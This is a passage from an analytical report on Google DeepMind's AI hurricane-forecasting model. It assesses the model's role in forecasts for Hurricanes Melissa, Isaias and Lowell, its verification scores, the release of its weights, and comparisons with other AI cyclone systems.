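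HAFS therefore got the storm's strength about right but its path wrong. The ECMWF's single forecast had a better path, but only some members of its ensemble predicted rapid strengthening. In *Hurricane Melissa*, the ECMWF's review of its own forecasts, Magnusson and Prates found that these members predicted it in runs from 23 to 25 October, but none predicted a pressure below 900 hectopascals, although the real storm's pressure fell below that. The ECMWF's AI ensemble missed the intensification altogether. By the evening of 23 October, WeatherNext Cyclones had a good path and a very strong storm in the same forecast, which was probably its most useful contribution.

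By the next morning, all of its members predicted that Melissa would reach at least Category 4, although the storm's winds were still only 40 knots. The members differed mainly in when the strengthening would begin.

On the morning of 25 October, about 40 of the 50 ensemble members predicted that Melissa would reach Category 5, but Papin wrote that he was "not ready to forecast that intensity yet given the track uncertainty". Six hours later, Melissa's winds had risen from 60 to 80 knots, and he forecast a peak of 140 knots. This was the first official forecast of Category 5, and it came a day after most of the ensemble's members had predicted it.

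Melissa's winds then increased by 50 knots in 24 hours. The strengthening paused on 26 October, but Melissa became a Category 5 hurricane the next day, with winds of 145 knots by 15:00 UTC, according to Discussion Number 25. Forecasters had expected an eyewall replacement, in which a new ring of thunderstorms forms around the old one and usually weakens the storm for a while. Radar on the morning of 28 October suggested that one might have begun, but aircraft then found that the winds had risen from 150 to 160 knots, according to Discussion Number 29. The eye came ashore near New Hope, in south-western Jamaica, at 17:25 UTC. The NHC's final report put Melissa's peak winds at 190 mph, or about 165 knots, according to The Watchers' *Post-season NHC report finds Melissa tied for strongest Atlantic hurricane* (2026). Only Hurricane Allen, in 1980, had reached that wind speed in the Atlantic.

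The official track forecasts did not improve steadily as landfall approached. The next table compares four forecasts for 18:00 UTC on 28 October, about half an hour after landfall. The storm was then near 18.2°N, 77.8°W, judging from the positions the NHC gave three hours before and after.

| Forecast issued at 21:00 UTC on | Predicted position | Approximate error |
|---|---|---|
| 23 October | 18.0°N, 78.4°W | 65 km |
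| 24 October | 17.9°N, 77.4°W | 55 km |
| 25 October | 18.8°N, 76.7°W | 135 km |
| 26 October | 18.4°N, 77.5°W | 40 km |

The forecast from three days ahead was the worst of the four, turning Melissa too soon and placing it already north of Jamaica by that time. Magnusson and Prates found the same early turn in both ECMWF ensembles around that date. The official track that evening was roughly a blend of HCCA and the Google DeepMind mean, so at least one of them probably also turned the storm too soon. The small error from five days ahead, about a fifth of the season's average, must therefore have been partly luck.

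### Did the model help make a historic forecast?

The NHC had never before predicted rapid intensification so far ahead. Almost five days before landfall, when Melissa was a 40-knot tropical storm, the centre predicted a 125-knot hurricane over western Jamaica, according to Reinhart's *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges*, an NHC review. The average five-day track error for Melissa was about half the average of the previous five years.

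Reinhart, a senior hurricane specialist at the centre, also writes that the NHC gave nearly three days' notice of a Category 5 landfall, but the discussions don't quite support this. The forecast issued 68 hours before landfall did predict a Category 5 hurricane, but it had Melissa weakening to Category 4 before reaching Jamaica. Discussions 20 and 21, issued the next day, still described a Category 4 landfall. The first forecast of Category 5 winds at the coast (140 knots) was in Discussion 23, about 38 hours ahead. The difference mattered little for people in Jamaica because, as forecasters repeatedly stressed, both categories cause catastrophic damage.

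The discussions show that the AI model helped. In most of their forecasts, forecasters placed the official track between HCCA and the Google DeepMind mean, or blended the two. They explained that the model had been among the best guidance for track and intensity earlier in the season. On 24 and 25 October, the official wind forecast was closer to the Google DeepMind mean than to any other guidance. Local 10 reports that the model made forecasters more confident in issuing unusually aggressive forecasts, which fits how Papin used the member counts.

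The model deserves less credit for the first forecast of rapid intensification, on 22 October. Papin based that forecast on the regional hurricane models, all of which showed significant strengthening, and on HCCA. He mentioned the Google DeepMind mean only when discussing the track. Lowry's comparison the next morning shows the official intensity forecast above the Google DeepMind mean and below HAFS, the leading physics-based model.

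Three days later, Papin cited both the Google DeepMind ensemble and HAFS-A in support of the first Category 5 forecast. HAFS had shown a similar peak "on and off" for several days, while the DeepMind ensemble had shown it consistently. Six hours later, the forecaster who wrote Discussion Number 19 kept the 140-knot peak and cited only the regional hurricane models.

The results don't suggest that forecasters simply copied the model. Reinhart found that the official intensity forecasts for Melissa had smaller errors than all the guidance up to four days ahead. The Google DeepMind mean's track forecasts were about as good as the official ones or slightly better, and considerably better than those of every other individual model. The Eyewall reached much the same conclusion in its review of the season.

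The AI model also made mistakes. On the night of 22 October, the NHC deliberately set its forecast track west of the Google DeepMind mean (Discussion Number 7), and Melissa took a more westerly path. The sudden jump the next day suggests that the earlier means had been too far north-east. Lowry noted that a few ensemble members curved the storm back towards the north-eastern United States or Atlantic Canada, but he considered these tracks unlikely.

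On 25 October, by contrast, the model did better than the other main models. It predicted that Melissa would move west or slightly south of west, while the ECMWF's physics-based model and HAFS predicted a drift west-north-west towards Jamaica. Over the next 12 hours the storm moved west-south-west.

Google DeepMind's claim that its model helped is therefore well supported, but its claim that this "enabled the NHC to issue an advance warning" is less well supported. Jamaica was already under a hurricane watch on the morning of 23 October, before the discussions first cited the ensemble's agreement on a major hurricane. The regional models were also predicting a very strong storm. Without the AI model, the NHC would almost certainly still have warned Jamaica, though perhaps with less confidence about the track and a lower forecast of the peak wind.

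### How Jamaica used the warning

Jamaica was under a tropical storm watch from the NHC's first discussion, a week before landfall. On the evening of 23 October, the NHC urged people there to rush their preparations to completion, citing the storm's slow movement, which threatened several days of heavy rain, landslides and damaging winds. It was telling them to "Seek shelter now" by the night of 25 October, two and a half days before landfall.

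Melissa killed 45 people in Jamaica and caused about $8.8 billion in damage, equal to 41 per cent of the country's annual economic output, according to The Watchers. One place recorded 817 mm of rain, and the storm surge reached 2 to 3.3 metres. The Eyewall attributes the relatively low death toll to Jamaica's preparedness and resilience, and criticises foreign commentators, including its own author, for underestimating both.

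Google DeepMind writes that the early warning gave "teams on the ground critical time to prepare", but doesn't name the teams or describe what they did with the time. Showing that the AI model saved lives would require identifying decisions, such as opening shelters or evacuating part of the coast, that officials would otherwise have made later or not at all. Even then, the aircraft crews, the other models, the forecasters and the Jamaicans who acted would also have contributed.

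Better wind forecasts for Jamaica could also have done little for Haiti, where floods from the storm's rain killed 43 people even though its centre never crossed the country. The NHC had warned of flash floods and landslides in Haiti since its first discussion of the storm.

### Can the model predict storms unlike those in its training data?

A common objection to AI weather models is that they learn from past weather and may fail in unprecedented conditions. The equations in a physics-based model should still apply to a storm stronger than any on record, but a neural network learns only from earlier storms, very few of which were as strong as Melissa. Users also can't easily tell when a forecast goes beyond what the training data can support. James Franklin, the retired NHC forecaster who co-wrote the *Nature* paper, described AI models to Connecticut Public (2025) as "something like a black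 box".

Melissa is encouraging evidence against the objection, but it was not really outside the record. The training data begin in 1979 and cover every ocean, so they include Allen, whose winds were equally strong, and Hurricane Patricia, which reached about 185 knots in the eastern Pacific in 2015. WeatherNext Cyclones also infers a storm's strength mainly from its surroundings, and Melissa's were typical for a strong hurricane, with very warm water and weakening shear.

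The member counts also don't distinguish a Category 5 peak of 137 knots from one of 165. The discussions say the ensemble supported a peak of about 140 knots, roughly 25 below Melissa's actual peak, but don't report how many members came close to 165. So the forecasts show that the model could predict a Category 5 hurricane days ahead, but they don't show that it could predict one of record strength.

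Physics-based models had trouble with Melissa's extreme strength too. Magnusson and Prates report that, after the rapid intensification, the ECMWF's analyses put the central pressure around 60 hectopascals too high, even though aircraft had measured the storm well. WeatherNext Cyclones starts from those analyses, so when a storm is already extreme, it has to work from an analysis that shows a much weaker one. Its most impressive forecasts came earlier, when Melissa was still weak and had no intense core for the analysis to miss.

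A single storm can't settle the question. A model that failed on half of all record-breaking hurricanes would have had an even chance of getting this one right. People also remember Melissa partly because the bold forecast came true, and are less likely to remember that the same model overestimated Typhoon Fung-Wong two weeks later. A stricter test would be to retrain the network without the strongest storms in the archive, then see whether its forecasts for those storms still reached Category 5.

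## Hurricane Isaias and the 2026 season

The 2026 season tested Google DeepMind's model on storms not included in the *Nature* paper, most of them in the Pacific. A very strong El Niño, a warming of the tropical Pacific that tends to suppress Atlantic hurricanes, limited the Atlantic to ten named storms, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026). Only Isaias became a hurricane. The eastern Pacific had 20 named storms and ten hurricanes, according to Commander's *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over* (2026).

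Averages over both oceans therefore mostly describe Pacific storms, and in 2025 the model's long-range track forecasts were more accurate than the official ones in the eastern Pacific but not in the Atlantic.

### Track and intensity errors in 2026

James Franklin, one of the paper's authors, scored the forecasts as the season progressed. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) presents his results up to 6 September for the Atlantic, eastern Pacific and central Pacific combined. GDMI, the early version of Google DeepMind's forecast, had a lower average track error than every other model in the comparison. It also beat the official forecast by as much as 30 per cent at five days.

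The article describes GDMI as better than all other publicly available guidance, a broader claim than Franklin's figures support. He left out both the ECMWF's physics-based model and its AI model, as the article notes, and the AI model had beaten the official track forecasts in 2025. The 30 per cent lead also doesn't show that Google DeepMind's model improved between the two seasons, because the mix of storms was so different. No Atlantic storm had become a hurricane by 6 September, so all the evidence on hurricanes came from the Pacific.

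On intensity, however, the model was only about level with the official forecast, and HCCA, a weighted consensus that corrects its member models for their recent biases, did better than both. Local 10 still compares the model's intensity forecasts favourably with those from HAFS. That would be an improvement on 2025, when HAFS had smaller intensity errors in the eastern Pacific beyond two days, but an average over three basins can't confirm an improvement there.

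Lowry (2026) reports in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* that, by mid-October, the model's track forecasts were still more accurate than the official ones in both oceans. These figures are preliminary. The NHC published its full verification of the 2025 season in March 2026, so final errors for 2026, separated by basin, are probably still months away. They may also show how well the model forecast Hurricane Polo, whose central pressure fell to 892 millibars. WeatherNation's *2026 Hurricane Season Wrap-Up* (2026) ranks that as the second lowest on record in the eastern Pacific, behind Patricia's in 2015.

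### Isaias: Louisiana or Florida

Isaias formed off the east coast of Mexico overnight on 6–7 October (Lapointe, *Tropical Storm Isaias Is Expected to Slam the Gulf Coast*, 2026). Conventional models first predicted that it would head towards south-eastern Louisiana. According to Meszaros's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026), Google DeepMind's model pointed to the western Florida Panhandle from the start. The two areas are roughly 300 km apart.

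EconoTimes' *NHC Shifts Isaias Forecast East as AI Models Point Farther East* (2026) describes how the National Hurricane Center (NHC) handled the disagreement on 7 October. The NHC's *Hurricane Isaias Discussion Number 7* (2026) gives the forecasters' reasoning the next morning.

| Time (US Eastern) | Hours to landfall | Storm and official forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October, 5 a.m. | 64.5 | tropical storm, forecast to peak at about 95 knots in two days |
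| 7 October, 11 a.m. | 58.5 | track moved east, but still west of GDMI and HCCA; coastal watches issued |
| 7 October, 11 p.m. | 46.5 | more weight on GDMI and HCCA; warnings being issued |
| 8 October, 5 a.m. | 40.5 | hurricane with 70-knot winds; track almost unchanged |
| 9 October, 9:30 p.m. | 0 | landfall near Destin, Florida, with winds of about 90 knots (Category 2) |

On the morning of 8 October, the physics-based models still had the storm further west than the AI models did. The forecaster kept the official track close to GDMI and HCCA, calling them "our best performing track guidance this year". Isaias is a clearer case than Melissa of the AI model affecting an official forecast, because the NHC followed it over most of the physics-based guidance. But GDMI wasn't the only reason for the eastern track, since HCCA was also east of the official forecast on 7 October.

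The physics-based models also predicted a weaker, slower storm, and the slower speed may explain much of the error in location. Isaias was moving east-north-east at 8 knots, which took it about 310 km further east each day. Forecasters expected high pressure building west from the Bahamas and a trough over the northern Gulf coast to turn it north. If a predicted storm was a day behind in moving east, it would have turned about 300 km too far west, roughly the distance between Destin and south-eastern Louisiana.

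Lowry reports an analysis by HurriLab, a weather technology company in North Carolina, that fits this explanation. The physics-based ensembles from the ECMWF and the US weather service predicted landfall too far west and at least 24 hours too late. Google DeepMind's forecasts from three days ahead predicted the time to within a few hours and the landfall point closest to Destin. A day's error in timing could be as dangerous as the error in location, because people might still have been preparing or evacuating when the storm arrived.

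HurriLab also scored each ensemble's full set of tracks with a version of the energy score that removes the advantage of having more members. Google DeepMind's forecasts scored best at every lead time. The AI ensembles from the ECMWF and NOAA came next, well ahead of the physics-based ensembles, whose track errors were more than double the five-year average.

HurriLab isn't a neutral judge, because its founder, Wallace Hogsett, led the adoption of AI models at the NHC and co-wrote the *Nature* paper before leaving to start the company in June 2026. But the NHC's discussion recorded the same split between models 40 hours before landfall, before anyone knew which models were right. A scoring choice that favoured Google also wouldn't explain why two rival AI ensembles did well. The larger limitation is that this was only one storm, and the physics-based models did unusually badly on it. Isaias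 also made landfall only about three days after it formed, so it was a poor test of forecasts four or five days ahead, where the model's lead over the official forecast was largest that year.

Michael Brennan, the NHC's director, told Meszaros that the centre's blend of guidance predicted Isaias's intensity more accurately than Google DeepMind's model, though Meszaros's article gives no figures. The storm was difficult to forecast. Winds rose from 70 knots on the morning of 8 October to about 105 knots early the next day, when aircraft found a Category 3 hurricane some 320 km south of the Panhandle, as Lowry reported in *Isaias a Major Hurricane, Poised to Strike the Northern Gulf Coast* (2026). The storm then weakened before landfall. The official forecast from 7 October got the timing of the peak about right but underestimated its strength by about 10 knots.

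### Accurate but jumpy: Hurricane Lowell

Hurricane Lowell passed close to the Hawaiian islands of Kauaʻi and Niʻihau in early September. In the 72 hours before its closest approach, its track shifted well to the east, which suddenly put the westernmost islands at risk of a direct hit. Google DeepMind's model had much lower average track errors for Lowell than any other model or the official forecast. But its predictions swung back and forth before settling on the eastward shift, while the NHC moved its forecast track gradually east. Franklin, quoted by Local 10, judged that the official forecast converged on the right track faster and with more consistent timing.

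One set of forecasts can have a smaller average error than another and still be harder to use. Suppose a storm hits an island, and four successive forecasts, issued six hours apart, put it 60 km east of the island, 60 km west, 40 km east and 40 km west. Their average error is 50 km. Another four forecasts move steadily closer, from 100 km west of the island to 80, 60 and 40 km west, and their average error is 70 km. The first set is more accurate, but an emergency manager who followed it would have seen the threatened side of the island change with each forecast.

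The NHC knowingly gives up some accuracy for this kind of stability. Some of the model's lead over the official track forecast therefore comes from forecasters choosing to wait until a shift in the guidance has lasted for several runs, but how much is unknown. Lowell is also evidence against the impression from 2025 that AI models give steadier tracks.

### A larger ensemble and a newer model

Google DeepMind ran 50 forecasts at a time in 2025 and up to 1,000 in 2026. The larger ensemble can't explain the model's low average errors. If an ensemble is reliable and its members typically differ from their true average by σ, then the typical error of the mean of N members is:

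error of the mean ≈ σ × √(1 + 1/N)

This gives 1.010σ for 50 members and 1.0005σ for 1,000, an improvement of about 1 per cent. The extra members are more useful for estimating the chances of rare outcomes. According to Local 10, Google and NOAA are experimenting with using the larger ensemble in the NHC's wind speed probabilities, which currently come from 1,000 randomly simulated versions of each storm.

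In figures for 2025 from Mark DeMaria, another of the paper's authors, the 50-member ensemble gave the best probabilities of rapid intensification two to three days ahead but did poorly at shorter lead times. The poor short-range results contrast with the *Nature* paper's favourable test, which covered only the first 24 hours. The faulty tracker in use until late September 2025 may partly explain them.

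Google released WeatherNext 3 on 3 September 2026, near the peak of the season. Google's *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026) presents hourly forecasts from live satellite images as the model's main advance. Earlier models had to wait for an ECMWF analysis, which is 6 to 12 hours old by the time it is used. WeatherNext 3 still needs an analysis, but it adds satellite images that are at least five hours more recent. It also has a larger network, with 32 layers instead of 24, and produces 64 forecasts per run. It still predicts storms by mapping their existence and properties on the 28 km grid, in six-hour steps.

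In tests on storms worldwide in 2024, WeatherNext 3 forecast track and intensity only slightly better than WeatherNext 2. The introduction to *WeatherNext 3* claims a substantial improvement in cyclone forecasts, which these small gains don't support. Forecasts of how far 34-knot winds reach improved more, mainly one to three days ahead. The developers also found that the new model's forecasts of intensity and size tended to vary too little, possibly because the larger network had fitted the limited storm records too closely. An ensemble with this fault will understate the chance of an unusually strong or large storm. The cyclone test used runs started every six hours, so it doesn't show whether hourly updates improve cyclone forecasts, though they added two to three hours of lead time for rain.

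The scores from different years belong to different versions:

| Result | Version |
|---|---|
| *Nature* test on storms of 2023 and 2024 | WeatherNext Cyclones, trained separately for each year |
| NHC verification of 2025 | WeatherNext Cyclones as it ran live, with a new tracker from 25 September |
| Franklin's figures for 2026 | live forecasts labelled GDMI, probably from WeatherNext Cyclones or the nearly identical WeatherNext 2 |
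| HurriLab's scores for Isaias | all current Google DeepMind versions, almost tied |
| small gains on storms of 2024 | WeatherNext 3 |

According to Google's guide to its Weather Lab website, the site uses WeatherNext Cyclones to track cyclones. By 10 September, it was also showing experimental WeatherNext 3 tracks for Lowell. WeatherNext 3 could have contributed little, if anything, to Franklin's September figures, because they end three days after its release. The near tie on Isaias also suggests that the older model could already forecast that storm's track accurately.

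The ECMWF upgraded the system that produces its analyses on 12 May 2026. According to *WeatherNext 3*, the live version of WeatherNext 2 had not trained on any analyses from the upgraded system, and the same is probably true of the older cyclone model. That would have made the 2026 season a harder test for the cyclone model, since it would have started every forecast from slightly unfamiliar data, but its track forecasts still led.

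### Forecasters' views after two seasons

Michael Lowry, Local 10's hurricane specialist and a former adviser to the NHC, told Meszaros that Google DeepMind's model was "by far and away, the best performing computer model that we've ever seen". Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, said that new models usually take years to refine, but this one started out in first place. He added that relying on it makes meteorologists "a little uncomfortable", because they like to know why a forecast is right. Lowry shares the concern, because forecasters also can't tell why the model's forecasts are sometimes wrong.

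Local 10, like others, argues for keeping physics-based models because AI models depend on them. This is a strong reason to keep making analyses, but a weaker one for running physics-based forecasts out to ten days, because an analysis needs only a short forecast to combine with new observations. AI may also take over making the analysis, which the hurricane specialist Bryan Norcross described to the South Florida Sun Sentinel (2026) as the next frontier.

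Brennan gave Meszaros a different reason. Every storm poses its own problems, he said, and a blend of the best models handles more of them. The 2026 intensity results support him, for Isaias and for the season to early September. The case is weaker for tracks, because an equal average of all the models would have pulled the Isaias forecast towards Louisiana. Forecasters had to judge which models to trust, and they had the season's earlier results to guide them.

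Brennan also said that even with a more accurate model, forecasters would still need to keep their message consistent between updates and translate a track and wind speed into the hazards people will face. He said the model still needs work, and his staff regularly send Google DeepMind feedback on it.

Lowry expects rapid progress, and told Meszaros that AI developers are making gains in a year that would once have taken a decade. That fairly describes the step from ENS to WeatherNext Cyclones, but the next step was smaller. *WeatherNext 3* reports a gain of about six hours of lead time in general weather forecasts, a little over a year after its predecessor. The traditional rate is a day per decade, or about two and a half hours a year, so progress was still more than twice as fast as before, but well short of a decade's worth in a year.

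## The released model and other AI systems for cyclones

Google DeepMind released the code and weights of WeatherNext Cyclones on 6 August 2026, the day the *Nature* paper came out. The weights are the values of the network's parameters after training. People outside Google can now run the model themselves on past and new storms. Before the release, they could test it only with forecasts produced on Google's computers.

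### Three models and their licences

The release covers three models. WeatherNext Cyclones, the model in the paper, ran live during the 2025 hurricane season. WeatherNext 2 is a nearly identical update that Google DeepMind put into regular use that October. It adds winds at 100 metres, and Alet and colleagues found that this addition makes very little difference to the other variables. Mini is a smaller version for people without powerful hardware.

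Google licenses the code and example notebooks under Apache 2.0 and everything else, including the weights, under Creative Commons Attribution 4.0. Both licences let people modify the material and use it commercially if they keep the required notices and credits. A weather service or an insurer could build its own product on the model, though Google offers no warranty.

| | Full model | Mini |
|---|---|---|
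| Grid spacing | about 28 km | about 111 km |
| Networks for each test year | 4 | 1 |
| Parameters in each network | 184 million | 57 million |
| Hardware | about 50 GB of memory per forecast | a small graphics processor or an ordinary one |
| Time for one 15-day forecast | about 1 minute on a TPU v5p | 20 to 25 seconds on a TPU v4 |

The full model can also run on an ordinary processor, but in a test reported by Hugging Face, a single six-hour step took 96 seconds. At that speed, a 15-day forecast would take over an hour and a half and an ensemble of 50 would take more than three days, which is too slow for live forecasting. Mini is more practical for small research groups. Hugging Face's *WeatherNext 2 Mini* describes it as intended for local testing, and people can try it in a free online notebook.

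### What the referees could not check

The journal's referees reviewed the paper without the model's weights. In the first round they received outline code for the forecasting step, plus code for the storm records and the tracker. The *Peer Review File* shows that they disagreed about whether this was enough. One said the code didn't explain the network's design and training. Another said nobody could run it without knowing which software it needed, and asked for a small version of the model. A third was satisfied because a reader could combine it with GraphCast's public code to train a similar model. In the second round, a referee ran a demonstration notebook easily but noted that the network's architecture and weights were still missing.

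The authors said they were waiting because the network was nearly identical in function to GenCast, whose code was already public, and because they were still preparing a rewritten version for release. They also said training needed Google's chips on a scale the referees couldn't match. In the meantime, referees could request weather forecasts from the live model through a public Google service.

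The paper also argued that the model had performed well in live use, unlike earlier AI weather models that developers had tested only on past data. This is a good argument for the 2025 results, but live forecasts from that year can't confirm the scores for 2023 and 2024, on which most of the paper's claims rest. Google published the code and weights once the journal accepted the paper, as promised.

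### Repeating the tests of 2023 and 2024

The release includes separate weights for each test year, so outsiders can test the model on storms that it didn't train on.

| Storms to forecast | Full model to use | Mini version to use |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | trained on data through 2022 | trained on data through 2022 |
| 2024 | trained on data through 2023 | trained on data through 2023 |
| 2025 | trained on data through 2024 | trained on data through 2023 |

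Repeating the whole test would take a lot of computation but is feasible. The years 2023 and 2024 contain 2,924 starting times, one every six hours. Running 50 forecasts for each, at a minute per forecast, would take about 100 days on one TPU v5p, or a day on 100 of them. Training a single yearly version takes more than 20 times as much computation as the whole test. Researchers could greatly reduce the computation for the test by running the model only when there was a storm to forecast and stopping each forecast after a week.

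It isn't clear whether anyone has repeated the full test yet. The version on Hugging Face, which an outside developer adapted to run in widely used software, comes with a much smaller check: a single six-hour forecast from 00:00 UTC on 7 October 2024, the same starting time as the Milton example. The error in air temperature near the ground was 0.8°C, compared with 2.6°C for a forecast that assumes no change. This suggests that the adapted code works, but it is weak evidence of forecasting skill because these weights were trained on data through 2024, including that day. The adaptation also leaves out the tracker, so users need Google's original code to get a storm's track.

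A full rerun could confirm that the released weights produce the published scores, but not that the weights for 2023 were trained without data from later storms. Outsiders must either trust the developers on that point or retrain the network.

The released weights allow a cleaner test on new storms. They were published on 6 August 2026, so they can't contain information about Hurricane Isaias, which formed in October. Anyone who runs them on Isaias also knows exactly which version of the model made the forecast, while the labels on live forecasts don't guarantee this.

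Google's list of open models still omits WeatherNext 3 and the weather-only network that the study used to measure the effect of joint training. The study promised a minimal version of its training code, but not the larger internal system it used.

### Three other designs

Other groups have built AI systems for cyclones in quite different ways.

| System | What it starts from | What it predicts |
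|---|---|---|
| WeatherNext Cyclones | two analyses of the world's weather | the weather, and each storm's track, wind, pressure and size |
| AIFS-TC | a finished forecast from the ECMWF's AI model | corrections to a storm's wind and pressure |
| BaguanCyclone | a finished forecast from Alibaba's AI model | a corrected track and wind |
| CycloneMAE | satellite images, nearby weather and the storm's last 24 hours | track, wind and pressure, with probabilities |

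The correction in AIFS-TC combines the outputs of two models. One uses decision trees, which sort cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, and works from 112 numbers such as the storm's predicted strength. The other is a neural network that detects patterns in the weather around the storm at four heights. The correction is a weighted average of the two, with 60 per cent of the weight on the trees and 40 per cent on the network. For example, if the original forecast is 50 knots and the trees would raise it by 40 knots and the network by 30, the correction is 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 30 = 36 knots, which raises the forecast to 86 knots.

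Anna Allen, a scientist at the University of Cambridge, gave the AI language model Claude Fable 5 the goal, the permitted data and the scoring rules for AIFS-TC, and the language model designed, trained and tested the system in a few hours. *AIFS-TC* reports that the language model tended to overcomplicate things, and that the team had it simplify its first version, with no loss of accuracy.

*Enhancing AI-Based Tropical Cyclone Track and Intensity Forecasting via Systematic Bias Correction* (Niu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes BaguanCyclone, which corrects forecasts of a cyclone's position and strength. One part maps where the centre is likely to be and takes the average position, which can fall between grid points. The other divides the surrounding area into regions, predicts the strongest wind in each, and uses the value for the region containing the centre. The maps resemble those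 in WeatherNext Cyclones, but BaguanCyclone makes them after the weather forecast is finished.

These corrections reduced the original model's track errors by 16 per cent and its intensity errors by 34 per cent. The meteorological observatory in Zhejiang, a province on China's east coast, used the system throughout the 2025 typhoon season. Niu and colleagues report average errors of about 86 km in track and 12 knots in wind, and write that the forecasts supported the evacuation of 97,000 people during Typhoon Co-May. Their summary gives no lead time for the averages, so they are hard to compare with other systems' errors. The evacuation is evidence that officials used the forecasts, but it doesn't show what they would have done without them.

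CycloneMAE predicts a storm's future directly, up to five days ahead, without needing a global forecast. In *CycloneMAE*, Hang, Xu and colleagues (2026) first trained a network to fill in hidden parts of satellite images and weather maps, which taught it what cyclones typically look like. They then trained it to make forecasts. On storms from 2020 to 2024, it had lower wind and pressure errors than the ECMWF, US and Chinese global physics-based models in the western Pacific, eastern Pacific and Atlantic. Its five-day wind errors were 4 to 20 per cent smaller than the ECMWF model's, depending on the region.

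Its tracks were better than the physics-based ones for the first day, but in most years they were clearly worse beyond two days in the western Pacific. Hang and colleagues attribute this to the limited area the network covers. Unlike a global model, it can't follow a distant weather system that will later steer the storm.

CycloneMAE may also help explain why coarse data can be enough to predict a storm's strength. Hang and colleagues estimated how much each input contributed to its forecasts. For the first day, wind forecasts depended heavily on satellite images of the storm's core and on surface pressure. At three to five days, they depended more on conditions high in the atmosphere around the storm. This fits the idea that fine detail matters most at short range, but the result is specific to CycloneMAE, and WeatherNext Cyclones may work differently.

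### Why most of the scores can't be compared

The error figures from these studies are not directly comparable because they come from different storms and rules. The US global model GFS, for example, had an average one-day track error of about 135 km in Hang and colleagues' test in the western Pacific, but 85 km in the NHC's 2025 figures for the Atlantic. A 50 km gap between two models in separate papers is therefore weak evidence that one is more accurate.

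AIFS-TC allows a more direct comparison because its developers scored it against Google DeepMind's model on the same 2025 storms. The table shows average wind errors in knots for forecasts from 12 hours to seven days ahead.

| Region | ECMWF's AI model, uncorrected | AIFS-TC | Google DeepMind's model | NHC official forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide | 28.9 | 10.8 | 10.2 | – |
| North Atlantic | 39.7 | 11.7 | 10.6 | 11.9 |
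| Eastern Pacific | 31.8 | 10.6 | 10.8 | 9.8 |
| Western Pacific | 22.4 | 9.8 | 9.0 | – |
| Northern Indian Ocean | 10.9 | 4.7 | 4.6 | – |
| Southern hemisphere | 25.0 | 10.7 | 11.4 | – |

These figures also cover regions missing from the *Nature* paper's 2025 test, which includes only the Atlantic and eastern Pacific. They suggest that Google DeepMind's model predicted wind about as well in the western Pacific, although the storm records there were still provisional. In the southern hemisphere, both AI systems underestimated winds by about 10 knots on average. The records may explain part of this error. Where US wind speeds were missing, the researchers converted values from other agencies, and a poor conversion would make both systems look wrong in the same direction.

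The worldwide gap between AIFS-TC and Google DeepMind's model is not statistically significant, but this doesn't prove that they are equally good, because the test covered only 70 storms, and even fewer for rapid intensification. For rapid intensification, the 95 per cent confidence interval for AIFS-TC's average error runs from about 15 to 29 knots, so it hardly matters that Maier-Gerber and colleagues put the average at about 23 knots instead of 20.9.

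The comparison may also be slightly unfair to Google DeepMind. The researchers took its forecasts from Weather Lab. If these were the forecasts as originally issued, those from before 25 September 2025 contained the tracker fault that made intensity forecasts worse. Google DeepMind also made its forecasts live, while the AIFS-TC team tested theirs after the season. However, the team kept the 2025 storms out of training and found that using only the storm data available in real time raised the errors by at most 0.3 knots.

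The official forecasts were at a disadvantage too, because the scores for both AI systems use late runs.

### Is one jointly trained model necessary?

The results from AIFS-TC show that it probably isn't for peak wind, and it doesn't seem to be for central pressure either. The average error in central pressure was 7.9 millibars for AIFS-TC and 7.8 for Google DeepMind's model.

But AIFS-TC needed a good weather forecast to start from. The ECMWF's AI model had already learned from decades of data how the atmosphere behaves, so the correction only had to learn how the model's errors relate to a storm's strength. The *Nature* paper's argument about scarce storm data is much stronger against a program that has to learn everything from storms alone. CycloneMAE is closer to that kind of program, and it has trouble with longer track forecasts.

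A separate correction also has practical advantages. Maier-Gerber and colleagues point out that one team can improve it while another works on the weather model. A single model is simpler to maintain, however, so the choice may depend on the organisation. A weather centre that already runs a global AI model can add a correction with few extra resources, but must recheck it whenever the underlying model changes.

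Even the correction may be partly avoidable, because ECMWF got better intensity forecasts from its AI model by fine-tuning it without multi-step training. For Cyclone Mocha in 2023, that version's four-day forecast gave a central pressure of 946 hectopascals, close to the observed 944. The version with the usual multi-step training gave 971, and the physics-based model gave 959. Leaving out multi-step training did make general weather forecasts somewhat less accurate.

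The case for joint training is stronger for storm size and probabilities, mainly because WeatherNext Cyclones already predicts them and AIFS-TC doesn't. But nothing obvious prevents a separate program from learning wind radii in the same way. The ECMWF has also tried its correction on an ensemble, for Hurricane Fausto in July 2026, and plans a real-time version for forecasters to evaluate. A fair test would compare full sets of wind probabilities from both approaches on the same storms.

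### Public data and the fear of a "solved problem"

One referee worried that the paper might make cyclone forecasting look like a solved problem while governments were cutting funds for some public weather services. The referee feared that research in tropical meteorology would suffer if readers believed AI had taken over the job. The referee asked the authors to state the model's limits and suggest further work for others, such as using observations more directly, improving storm records outside US waters and forecasting rain.

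The authors expanded their conclusion and toned down their language, for example by no longer claiming to have "overcome" a long-standing challenge. They also added that cyclone forecasting remained a fertile field for AI research. The referee replied that this missed the point, because much of tropical meteorology uses little or no AI. The authors answered that they couldn't make firm statements about the future of non-AI research without stronger evidence. They had discussed at conferences how AI and non-AI approaches could coexist, and they thought the limitations in the paper showed where more work was needed.

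That answer is too cautious. The authors could have explained how much their model depends on public institutions today without predicting the future of meteorology.

| What the model uses | Who provides it | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather | ECMWF | most of the training |
| operational analyses | ECMWF | the last stage of training, and the start of every live forecast |
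| reviewed storm records | the NHC, the US Joint Typhoon Warning Center and agencies in other countries | training and scoring |
| live reports of storms' positions and strength | forecast centres | starting the tracker and correcting late forecasts |

All of these depend in turn on observations from satellites, aircraft, ships and weather stations. If governments cut those observations, the analyses would get worse, and so would the AI forecasts that start from them. Poorer storm records would do harm more slowly, because future models would have worse examples to learn from and their errors would be harder to detect.

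The other three systems depend on much the same sources. AI forecasts therefore reduce the computing needed for one step in forecasting, but they make the public data behind that step more valuable. Open weights now let a small weather service run the model without Google, but the service still needs a fresh ECMWF analysis for every forecast.

### Hazards the model does not forecast

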